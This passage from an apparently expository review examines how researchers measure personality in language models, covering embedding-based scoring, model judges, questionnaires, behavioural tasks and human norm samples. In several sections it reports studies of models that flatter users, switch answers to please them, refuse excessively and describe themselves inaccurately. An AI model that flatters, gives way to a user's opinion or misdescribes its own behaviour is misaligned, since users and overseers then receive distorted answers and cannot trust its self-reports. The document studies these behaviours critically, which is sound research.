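Its weakness is in the third step. Suppose a reply to the festival question has similarities of 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52 to the answers scored 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. To keep the example simple, we can turn these into probabilities by dividing each similarity by their sum, 2.87. Dey and colleagues instead use a softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity and then divides each result by the sum of the results.

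| Score of the answer | Similarity to the reply | Probability, dividing by the sum | Probability, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 21.6% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 20.9% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Expected score | | 3.09 | 3.05 |

The reply is closest to the highest answer, but its expected score is barely above the midpoint, and a score drawn at random is nearly as likely to be a 1 as a 5.

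The similarities are close together because all five answers are about the same man and the same festival, and embeddings reflect a sentence's subject as well as its attitude. Dey and colleagues may have added to the problem by asking GPT-4o for answers ranging from very high to low while telling it not to make the levels obvious.

If a model wrote the highest answer word for word, and that answer had a similarity of 0.6 to each of the other four, the softmax would still give an expected score of only 3.18. As long as no similarity is negative, the expected score for a reply to a five-answer question must fall between about 2.4 and 3.6. For the two other tests, whose answers count only as 5 or 1, the limits are about 2.1 and 3.9. Differences between the tests' free-text scores could therefore come partly from how the scores are calculated.

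Multiplying the similarities by a constant before taking the exponential would spread the scores out. With a multiplier of 20, the reply in the example would score 3.86. The paper's formula has no such multiplier, but code sometimes differs from the published formula, so anyone reusing the method should check the released code.

### The check on 540 replies

Dey and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings of 540 replies, ten for each combination of six countries, three models and three tests. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 across countries, which is respectable for such a simple method. The automatic scores therefore share 37% to 53% of their variation with the human ratings. With 90 replies per country, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.73, so the differences between countries could easily be due to chance.

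However, a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level. If human raters give three replies a 5, a 3 and a 1, and the automatic method gives them 3.05, 3.00 and 2.95, the correlation is a perfect 1. Dey and colleagues also measure how far the models' distribution of scores is from that of real people, which depends on the level and spread of the scores. The check therefore supports using the method to rank replies, but gives little support to the distributions.

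The correlations also seem too high to come from single random draws. If the probabilities are as even as those in the example, a draw is almost pure noise and would have close to zero correlation with the human ratings. Unless the code makes the probabilities less even, the check probably used something steadier, such as the expected score or the closest answer. In that case, it did not test the random draws that make up the final distributions.

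Dey and colleagues describe the raters' task in two ways, once as matching replies to the prepared answers and once as rating the trait from 1 to 5. Matching would show that people and embeddings pick similar answers, but not that the answers are good measures of openness. Rating the trait directly is a stronger test. Even then, if the correlations pool all five traits, they could be high because the models' replies are usually agreeable and seldom neurotic. A method could pick up that general difference without distinguishing a very agreeable reply from a mildly agreeable one.

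### A language model as judge

A researcher can also give the text to another language model with a description of the trait and ask for a score. This needs no reference answers, works on text of any length, and costs far less than human raters, though it still takes time and money. Di Cursi and colleagues used about a month of computing time for their experiments, spread over three machines with modest graphics cards, and tried only one prompt with GPT-4 to save on both.

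One study asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each Big Five trait was present in a text, yes or no. The texts were 2,467 essays in which people wrote down their thoughts as they came, the Facebook updates of about 250 users, and 14,221 Reddit posts. Each combination of model, prompt, trait and set of texts was a separate experiment, for a total of 135.

Plain accuracy can be misleading in this kind of test. Llama 3.1 classified 63.2% of the Facebook users correctly on openness, but 70.4% of the users counted as open, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate. The model correctly identified only 18% of the users who were low in openness. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore also computed separate F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of users with the trait that the model identifies.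 The score for "no" is calculated the same way for users without the trait, and it is 0 for a model that always answers "yes".

Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 of 0.5 for both answers. Accuracy in those 13 ranged from 50.4% to 60.8%, where random guessing would give 50%, and three of them were less accurate than always giving the more common answer. The best result came from Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, judging the agreeableness of Facebook users. It is the best of 135 attempts and is based on only 250 people, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy. GPT-4's 59.3% for agreeableness in the essays is better evidence of a real signal, because it is based on more than 2,400 texts, but the signal is weak. Di Cursi and colleagues report that systems from before large language models were also usually around 60% accurate.

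Text length may be part of the reason. The median essay had 726 words, and the median Reddit post had 25. Only one of the 13 better results came from Reddit, with an accuracy of 51.0%. The scenario replies that Dey and colleagues score are closer in length to the Reddit posts.

The prompt also changed the models' errors. When Di Cursi and colleagues added a fuller description of the trait, with typical behaviours and adjectives, the models correctly identified more of the people who had it but also attributed it to more people who did not. A fuller description of agreeableness may therefore raise a judge's agreeableness scores on its own. But the fuller prompt nearly eliminated unusable answers. With the short prompt, one small model, Phi-3, failed to give a valid answer for more than 80% of the essays.

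These results don't show how well the best current models would do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, the open models have only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a yes-or-no answer discards a lot of information. Studies that asked for scores on a scale more often found modest positive correlations. Matšenas and colleagues cite work by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook posts, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33.

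The test was also harder than it looks. The simple prompt for the open models asked for judgements of the text and not the person, partly because models often refuse to assess people, but the correct answers came from the writers' own questionnaires. If an extravert wrote a quiet essay, a judge that accurately described it as quiet would be marked wrong, although researchers want exactly this judgement when they measure the traits expressed in a model's output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, warn against confusing using models to assess people with assessing the models themselves, because the two require different standards of evaluation. Most of the accuracy figures above are for assessments of people. They are a reason to distrust an unchecked judge, but they don't give its error rate on text written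 by a model.

### Twenty short chats and a questionnaire

Matšenas and colleagues tested whether a conversation could replace a questionnaire for measuring people's personality. Each of the 33 participants had 20 brief chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each chat started from a prepared question and ended once the model had enough information or the participant had sent ten messages. A separate model then read each participant's 20 transcripts and rated each trait from 0 to 120. Afterwards, the participants filled in the IPIP-50 questionnaire.

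The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. These correlations are higher than most from text that people wrote for other purposes, which fits the idea that asking the right questions helps. But with 33 people, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion, so the order of the traits could well change in another sample. Extraversion, the best-measured trait here, did not appear among Di Cursi and colleagues' 13 better results.

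Matšenas and colleagues also describe the scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism as statistically equivalent between the two methods. This claim is too strong, because it rests only on the lack of a significant difference between the average scores of 33 people. Even equal averages would not show that the methods are equivalent, since two methods can agree on the average and still rank the participants differently. Extraversion shows that agreement on averages and agreement on rankings are separate, because it had the highest correlation between the methods but also a significant difference in averages.

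The scoring model's instructions may have helped the averages to match. It had to keep scores near the middle, between 50 and 70, whenever it had too little information about a trait. This caution is sensible when scoring one person, but across a group it pulls scores together, much as the softmax does. A researcher who used the same prompt on a model's vague replies would get moderate scores, and couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the model was moderate or its replies gave too little evidence.

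Participants rated the results from the chat and the questionnaire as about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5. People tend to accept quite generic descriptions of themselves, so these ratings mostly show that the chat's results were believable. Participants also always did the chat first, which may have affected their questionnaire answers.

### When judges agree with each other

Researchers often support a scoring method by showing that two judges give similar scores. Such agreement is evidence that the method is reliable, but not that it is valid. In a 2025 study described by Di Cursi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 and a smaller version of it score the personalities of 102 people from 15-minute interviews. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.50 or more, but their correlations with the people's own questionnaire scores were mostly absent or negative.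 The one exception was agreeableness, at 0.25. The questionnaire was a crude measure, with only ten questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Suppose that half of the variation in each judge's agreeableness scores comes from how polite the text is and half from random error, and that politeness is unrelated to the writer's agreeableness. Two judges' scores would then correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0 with the trait. Averaging the scores of more judges would make them more reliable, but only as a measure of politeness. A single judge's scores would correlate with politeness at 0.71, and the average of ten judges' scores at 0.95, while the correlation with agreeableness would stay at 0.

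Language models are especially likely to share this kind of mistake, because developers train them on similar text and tune them to behave in similar ways. Di Cursi and colleagues note that several studies found that models tend to make flattering judgements, such as high openness and low neuroticism. When the text comes from a polite, positive chat model, its tone and the judging model's bias push the score in the same direction.

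Comparing several traits and methods at once can reveal a shared mistake. If a method works, its conscientiousness scores should be closer to another method's conscientiousness scores than to its own scores for a different trait. Matšenas and colleagues grouped their ten sets of scores by similarity, and most traits passed this test, but the chat scores for conscientiousness were grouped with the chat scores for extraversion instead of the questionnaire scores for conscientiousness. With 33 people this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the scoring model had rated talkative participants as more organised.

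Researchers can also check a judge against personalities assigned in the prompt, as in *PersonaLLM*, but this check has a different weakness when the judge is similar to the model that wrote the text. Both models may associate extraversion with the same clichés, such as exclamation marks and talk of parties, and the judge would then recover the assigned trait by recognising them.

A more demanding test would separate the trait from the cue the judge might be using. Suppose a friend asks for help with moving house. One person replies, "I'm so sorry, I'd have loved to, but I can't. I hope it goes wonderfully!" and another replies, "Fine. I'll be there at eight." Only the second person agrees to help. A judge that consistently rates the first reply as more agreeable is probably scoring politeness, even if many other judges agree with it.

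## Do fixed answers predict what a model writes or does?

Scoring free text is slow and judges make mistakes, so a questionnaire would be a convenient substitute if its scores predicted how a model writes and acts. Some evidence suggests that they do when a model plays an assigned persona. Most studies of models' ordinary replies and choices have found weak or inconsistent links to questionnaire scores, though one study from June 2026 is a partial exception.

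### Personas and their social media posts

The best-known case for questionnaires is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which Serapio-García and colleagues first released in 2023 and published in peer-reviewed form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says the method can test how well an evaluation predicts "behaviour in the real world".

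Besides the two Big Five questionnaires, the 18 models took 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. Each model answered with 1,250 different combinations of a short biography and question wording. One biography mentions mushroom ravioli, a father the speaker has never met and a job in an animal shelter. The researchers treated each combination as one simulated respondent, so they could compare the same respondent's scores on different tests.

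Models with extra training in following instructions (instruction tuning) did well. Among versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, the tuned ones had average reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s, while the untuned one's reliabilities ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. For one tuned version, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.05 for the untuned version. In the largest model, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, a link also found in people.

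All of these results compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, and Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that the shared format could produce the agreement. They therefore had the largest tuned model write social media posts. Each prompt set one trait to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". The model wrote 100 posts for each of 2,250 simulated people (consistent with 5 traits × 9 levels × 50 biographies), or 225,000 posts in total. The researchers report that the assigned personality verifiably influenced the posts.

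As with the questionnaires, however, any agreement may come from the persona in the prompt. Suppose the assigned level accounts for 60% of the variation in test scores and 60% of the variation in the posts, and the remaining variation in the scores is unrelated to that in the posts. The scores and posts would then correlate at 0.60. That correlation would still help a company check whether a character prompt works.

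### Questionnaires and likely replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the replies the models were likely to give to everyday requests. The models had 4 billion to 235 billion parameters and were not given a persona.

The requests came from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real questions to chatbots and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in short questionnaires and rated how closely the replies resembled their own thinking. A reply counts towards agreeableness if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' agreeableness scores, so no judge has to decide which trait a reply shows.

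Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce these replies, none of which the models wrote themselves. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a three-word reply has word probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. The researchers took the logarithm of each reply's probability, which is −4.6 in this example. For each trait, they averaged the logarithms within each request and then averaged the results across requests. The trait with the highest average ranks first.

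They then compared this ranking of the five traits with the ranking from a questionnaire. Identical rankings correlate at 1, and swapping two neighbouring traits lowers the correlation to 0.90. On average across the eight models, rankings from the 44-statement and 10-statement versions of the Big Five Inventory correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.26 and 0.11, respectively, with the ranking from the reply probabilities.

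A ranking of five traits is a crude measure, and results for individual models varied widely. For the longer questionnaire, agreement with the reply probabilities ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Qwen3-235B had the highest, but it also had the lowest agreement between its two questionnaires, at 0.21. Even so, the difference between 0.77 and the two lower averages is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

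The gap could partly come from how the replies were scored. Each extra word multiplies a reply's probability by another number below 1, so traits with longer replies would rank lower. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison using the average per word, and the gap remained significant. But some requests have more predictable answers than others, and the traits do not all draw on the same requests. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same request would control for this better.

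The researchers also checked whether people's questionnaire answers predict how they rate these replies. They estimated the links between replies and traits or values from four-fifths of the participants, then tested those links on the rest, who gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. This makes it less likely that the replies alone explain the low agreement. But rating how much a reply resembles one's own thinking is also self-report, so the check does not show that the questionnaires predict what people would write.

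The same is true of the models, since preferring one prepared reply to another is different from writing one. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every request, then ranked these and the five prepared replies by probability. The most likely prepared reply typically came fourth out of 15, so the models could plausibly have written something like it. A reader might still find different traits in the models' own replies. The researchers place their measure between a questionnaire and free generation.

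### When the question gives away the trait

Models answer questionnaires consistently. In Song and colleagues' data, the trait a statement is meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in answers to the longer Big Five questionnaire, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But it explained no more of the variation in the reply probabilities than would be expected by chance.

One possible reason is that the statements reveal what they measure. "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. A Value Portrait item for the same trait is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and its wording doesn't name the trait. A model that identifies the trait from the wording can give consistent answers by describing an agreeable character, even if it doesn't behave that way elsewhere.

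To test this, the researchers showed seven models each item with a definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the longer Big Five questionnaire and 0.80 for the shorter one. For the Value Portrait items it was 0.09, which is near chance. These items were given trait labels based on modest correlations in people's ratings, so the score may also be low because some items measure the trait too weakly for any reader to identify it.

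Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 questionnaire statements, 44 about the Big Five and 40 about values, to make the trait or value less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24% on the Big Five questionnaire, and it fell in all eight models. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and could be due to chance. Average agreement with the reply probabilities rose for both questionnaires.

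This is good evidence that obvious wording makes answers more consistent, but some of the drop may come from changes in meaning. For example, a talkative person could reasonably deny talking long after everyone else has finished. Giving both versions to people would show how much the rewriting lowers consistency in human answers.

In a further test, the researchers told seven models to answer as personas such as a man, a left-wing person or someone over 80. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting changes with the differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. The test covered only values, such as tradition and achievement, because the survey data contained no Big Five scores. The average similarity was 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. The shifts in the questionnaire answers were also about three times as large as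 the differences between the human groups.

The reply probabilities did change when a model had a persona. The change's similarity to the human pattern was −0.59 for the male persona, 0.62 for the female, 0.65 for the left-wing and −0.69 for the right-wing. Men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so the male and female scores would have opposite signs if both prompts shifted the replies in roughly the same way. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have concluded that the models imitate these groups fairly well.

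### Twelve models in psychological tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaires with behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. Twelve instruction-tuned models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. In separate sessions, they did four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing rewards against penalties.
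- In a word-association task, it pairs names from two social groups with good or bad qualities, which gives a measure of stereotyping.
- In a set of factual questions, it states its confidence in each answer and then reviews it. The researchers checked whether the confidence matched the model's accuracy and whether it stayed the same on review.
- In a test of sycophancy (going along with the user), it answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score depends on how often it switches.

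The researchers ran each test 27 times per model, with different system prompts, temperatures and repeats. They estimated whether runs with higher trait scores also showed more or less of each behaviour. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, where guessing would give 50%. Across all associations, significant or not, most models matched the human direction close to 50% of the time. Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was the only model clearly above chance.

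Chance alone would make about 5% of the associations significant, so 24% is more than expected. The settings may have changed some answers and some behaviour together, though in no consistent direction, or the analysis may have understated its uncertainty.

The design also makes a relationship hard to find. Differences between runs of one model come from the prompt, the temperature and random sampling. Testing whether these differences in scores predict behavior is a bit like asking whether someone takes more risks on days when they rate themselves slightly more extraverted. If the model has a stable trait, its score will barely vary between runs, so it cannot predict much. Han and colleagues found that Big Five scores varied 40% less in tuned models than in untuned ones.

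Personas produce much larger differences in trait scores, so they offer a better test. When Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. In their main analysis, each standard deviation of extra agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03, which is almost no effect. Across the three ways they wrote the persona prompt, the largest figure for sycophancy was only about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

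Agreeableness and sycophancy are different. A kind person may refuse to change their mind about a moral dilemma, and a model could express an agreeable persona through its tone without changing its answer. In the emotional labour study described earlier, GPT-5.4's conscientious characters chose deep acting more often, but the study measured that behaviour with fixed answers too. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compares task performance with and without a personality prompt and reports effects on both capabilities and safety. Personality prompts can therefore affect more than a model's self-description, but performance may not change in the way the trait would suggest.

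### Questions written for language models

The Big Five could also be the wrong set of traits. People differ in how easily they worry or make friends, but chat models may differ more in how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives psychometric reasons to question the use of Big Five tests on language models.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new questions about behaviours seen in language models, including flattery, excessive refusal and unrequested detail. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times. The answers to the 240 rating-scale questions formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales were highly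 reliable, at 0.93 or above, and the same groups appeared in both halves of the data.

Contreras then gave every model 20 ordinary requests five times each and collected 2,500 replies. Three language models rated every reply on the five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300, or about 12 per model. This design compares models with one another, which is what someone choosing between two assistants needs.

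The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the quality being rated. Agreement between human and model judges also averaged 0.51, so the replies contained differences that observers could detect.

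The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with self-report on that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The models' self-reports hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). Contreras suggests that the self-reports reflect how much unrequested material readers notice, rather than length itself.

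The self-reports also depended on the question format. Contreras asked about the same behaviours with rating scales, on which the models described themselves, and with scenarios, in which they chose between four actions. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, even though the questions concerned behaviours that language models actually show.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it comes from a single test with no correction for the other comparisons. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against a language-model judge could conclude that it works even though people's ratings would not support that conclusion.

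### Asking about the behaviour itself

Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which correlations between the two rarely exceed 0.20. Intentions to perform a specific behaviour correlate with that behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, therefore tested whether more specific questions would predict what models do.

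They used the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people's attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control shape their intentions, which in turn shape their behaviour. The questions specify an action and its setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

Eleven models answered these questions and the Big Five Inventory, and also did versions of the four tasks from the earlier study. The researchers varied whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and whether the model had one of 30 personas or only different technical settings. The table shows correlations for the planned-behaviour questions. Its last column shows how consistent the behaviour was between the two kinds of session under the same settings.

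| Behaviour and what the questions measured | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention to avoid it) | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

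When the researchers left out implicit bias, the planned-behaviour questions correlated with behaviour in the same conversation at 0.40 on average, which is close to the human figure. On the same three tasks, the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

Some of this advantage probably comes from suggestion. The planned-behaviour questions ask the model to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy they have just evaluated. The Big Five statements don't suggest any policy for the task. The effect was clearest for sycophancy. When the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations, the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed and the correlation disappeared. Separate conversations are closer to normal use, because ordinary users don't give an assistant a questionnaire about sycophancy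 before asking for its opinion.

The link between attitude and behaviour weakened less for honesty. Models with a more favourable attitude to careful confidence judgements in one conversation still tended to make them in another. Across all tasks, though, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. For Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

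The result for implicit bias is harder to interpret, because when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, its associations were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal. The link is stable enough to be useful for prediction, but a developer who took the self-report at face value would wrongly expect the model's associations to be less stereotyped.

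Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the lost correlations with behaviour. The correlation stayed weak for sycophancy and became weaker for honesty. This agrees with the earlier finding that a persona changes a model's self-description more easily than its choices.

### Which explanations fit

Item recognition explains why questionnaires agree with each other and why personas change the answers so much, but it does not by itself explain why the answers fail to predict behaviour. A model could recognise that a question is about honesty and still be honest. The planned-behaviour questions also gave the best predictions, even though they name the behaviour openly.

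Contreras suggests that developers' later training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared the results with developers' documents and known failures. Models known to flatter users and invent facts described themselves as kind and precise. This fits Contreras's explanation, but the study did not test whether the models that claim to be kindest also flatter most.

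The scores may also mostly reflect answering habits, such as agreeing with every statement. That habit looks inconsistent when a test includes reverse-keyed statements, where agreeing indicates less of the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models self-reports and behavioural tasks. They found that the share of items on which trait and bias favour opposite answers almost entirely predicts how reliable a test appears.

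*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated tests give stable profiles that differ between models. This is compatible with the previous finding, because an answering habit can also be stable and differ between models. Neither finding makes the profile a good guide to behaviour. The study also calls the construct validity of human tests for models provisional.

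The Big Five's vocabulary explains less of the weak prediction than one might expect, since Contreras replaced it and still found an average correlation of 0.09. Vocabulary may matter for particular qualities, such as verbosity. Specific intentions predicted better than broad traits, which suggests that narrower questions help, but much of the improvement came from asking the questions immediately before the task.

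The link between questionnaire answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy because the two were measured in separate sessions. The Big Five predicted almost nothing in Kocielnik and colleagues' tasks even when the questionnaire was still in the conversation, so separate sessions cannot be the reason there.

Weak tasks probably explain some of the poor results in *The Personality Illusion*. One card game gives little information about a broad trait, and the runs the paper compared differed only in their settings. Weak tasks are a less convincing explanation for Contreras's result, because observers could detect differences in the replies and agreed about them.

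Kocielnik and colleagues tested 88 combinations of model, task and trait, with about 54 observations each, which allows a rough check on whether the Big Five tests were too small to detect a correlation. If the true correlations were all 0.20, the human figure, we would expect about 27 of the 88 to be statistically significant. Only three were, and only one of those was in the expected direction. However, the human figure comes from differences between people, while these correlations come from differences between runs of the same model, so a smaller correlation would not be surprising.

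For specific intentions, the human correlation is 0.47. The three correlations for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking in separate conversations have a simple average of about 0.19, less than half the human correlation. Most of that average comes from honesty.

Comparing Contreras's 0.09 with the human figure of 0.20 for broad traits understates the gap between models and people. The 0.20 is for particular behaviours, while Contreras averaged ratings over several replies, which should make a trait easier to detect. For example, if a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate at 0.10 with one another, the trait will correlate at about 0.53 with their average. A fair human comparison would therefore probably be well above 0.20.

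## Which human norms are models compared with, and how sound are they?

A researcher who tells a model to simulate Brazilians needs to know how real Brazilians score. Researchers usually compare the model's scores with a human norm distribution, the spread of trait scores in a sample of people from that country. Dey and colleagues took the distributions for CulturalPersonas, their test of 3,000 scenario-based questions, from visitors to a psychologist's website.

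### Who filled in the questionnaires

The psychologist is John A. Johnson of Pennsylvania State University. His site offers the IPIP-NEO, teaches visitors about the Big Five and gives them a written description of their results. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (2014), Johnson reports 307,313 usable responses to the 300-statement version and 619,150 to the 120-statement version, gathered over about 12 years. He removed duplicates and questionnaires with careless, missing or inconsistent answers, which eliminated about 8% of responses to the 300-statement version.

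Dey and colleagues used the 307,313 responses but describe them as answers to the 120-statement version. The file descriptions in Kajonius and Johnson (2019), *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*, show that they come from the longer version. The mistake probably did little harm, but the file for the shorter version has twice as many people and might have given larger samples for the smaller countries.

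Those samples vary widely in size. The last column below shows what the margin of error for a country's average trait score would be, in standard deviations, if its visitors were a random sample of the population.

| Country | People | Share of all responses | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 212,625 | 69.2% | ±0.004 |
| India | 2,841 | 0.9% | ±0.04 |
| South Africa | 927 | 0.3% | ±0.06 |
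| Brazil | 661 | 0.2% | ±0.08 |
| Japan | 398 | 0.1% | ±0.10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 98 | 0.03% | ±0.20 |

The visitors chose to take part, so they were not a random sample. They could read English, had internet access and were curious enough about themselves to rate 300 statements. Their average age was 25, and about 60% were women. Many students in the United States could fit this description. In Japan or Saudi Arabia, someone who volunteers to answer 300 questions in English is probably less typical, and may well be more educated and more open to foreign things than most people there.

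A large sample doesn't correct for self-selection. If Americans who take personality tests for fun are 0.2 standard deviations more open than other Americans, the average of 212,625 of them will be about 0.2 standard deviations too high, even though its margin of error is tiny.

In *Personality Profiles of Cultures*, McCrae and Terracciano (2005) had students in 51 cultures rate someone they knew well on a 240-statement Big Five questionnaire. Students were randomly assigned to rate a man or a woman who was either 18 to 21 or over 40. This produced about 12,000 descriptions, an average of 238 per culture. The older people were rated lower in neuroticism, extraversion and openness and higher in agreeableness and conscientiousness, so a norm based mostly on people in their twenties will differ from the adult population because of age alone.

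Schmitt, Allik and colleagues (2007), in *The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits*, used self-reports instead. They translated the Big Five Inventory into 28 languages and collected answers from 17,837 people in 56 nations, an average of about 320 per nation. The five-trait structure appeared in all major regions, and openness scores in South America and East Asia differed significantly from those elsewhere. Dey and colleagues cite both studies but took their norms from neither.

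Sampling only one place in a country can mislead even a carefully planned study. McCrae and Terracciano had four American sites. On extraversion, people described by students in San Francisco fell exactly in the middle of the 51 cultures, while those described by students in Iowa scored above every culture in the study. A researcher with only one of these sites could have concluded that Americans are average or that they are the most extraverted of all the cultures studied. The three Brazilian sites, however, did not differ significantly.

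Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020), a blog post comparing Japan and the United States, explains that regional differences are small, but national differences are too, so even a small regional bias can outweigh them. McCrae and Terracciano's figures also show small national differences. Average scores spanned only 0.75 standard deviations for neuroticism and 1.23 for openness from the lowest culture to the highest. The Saudi margin of ±0.20 is substantial compared with those ranges.

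### When equal scores mean different things

Even with perfect samples, researchers can compare countries' averages only if the test works the same way in each country, which psychologists call measurement invariance. The weakest form requires only that the same statements group into the same traits across countries. A stricter form requires each statement to be equally closely tied to its trait everywhere. Comparing averages also requires that people with the same trait level give the same answers, whichever country they live in. McCrae and Terracciano call this scalar equivalence.

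The item response model described earlier shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose the item "I am always prepared" has a loading of 1 in two countries, but the threshold for agreeing is 0 in country A and 1 in country B, where people expect more preparation before they would use the word. A person of average conscientiousness would agree with a probability of 50% in A and 27% in B, so country B would look less conscientious even if its people were no different. A translation that used a slightly stronger word for "prepared" could have the same effect.

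Thalmayer and Saucier, who tested several inventories in 26 nations, point out that researchers commonly use the Big Five across cultures without strong evidence of invariance. Schmitt and colleagues also accept that reliable scales and a stable five-part structure are not enough to determine how to interpret differences in averages.

McCrae and Terracciano defend the norms by arguing that if translation and local habits shifted scores at random, the relationships between the 30 narrower traits that make up the Big Five should break down when whole cultures are compared. They simulated this by shuffling people into 201 made-up cultures and adding random errors to the averages. Errors of about 0.3 standard deviations lowered the match with the standard five-trait structure from nearly 1 (a perfect match) to 0.49, and errors half that size lowered it to 0.79. In the real data, four of the five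 traits clearly kept their structure (extraversion was broader than usual), so random distortions of this kind were probably small.

But this argument covers only errors that affect the narrower traits separately. If people in one country judge themselves harshly on everything to do with conscientiousness, their scores for orderliness, dutifulness and self-discipline will all drop together. The trait structure will stay intact, but the national average will be wrong. Agreement between different methods is a better check, and it was mixed. National averages from the students' ratings correlated significantly with averages from earlier self-reports for neuroticism, extraversion and openness. There was only a trend for conscientiousness and no match for agreeableness.

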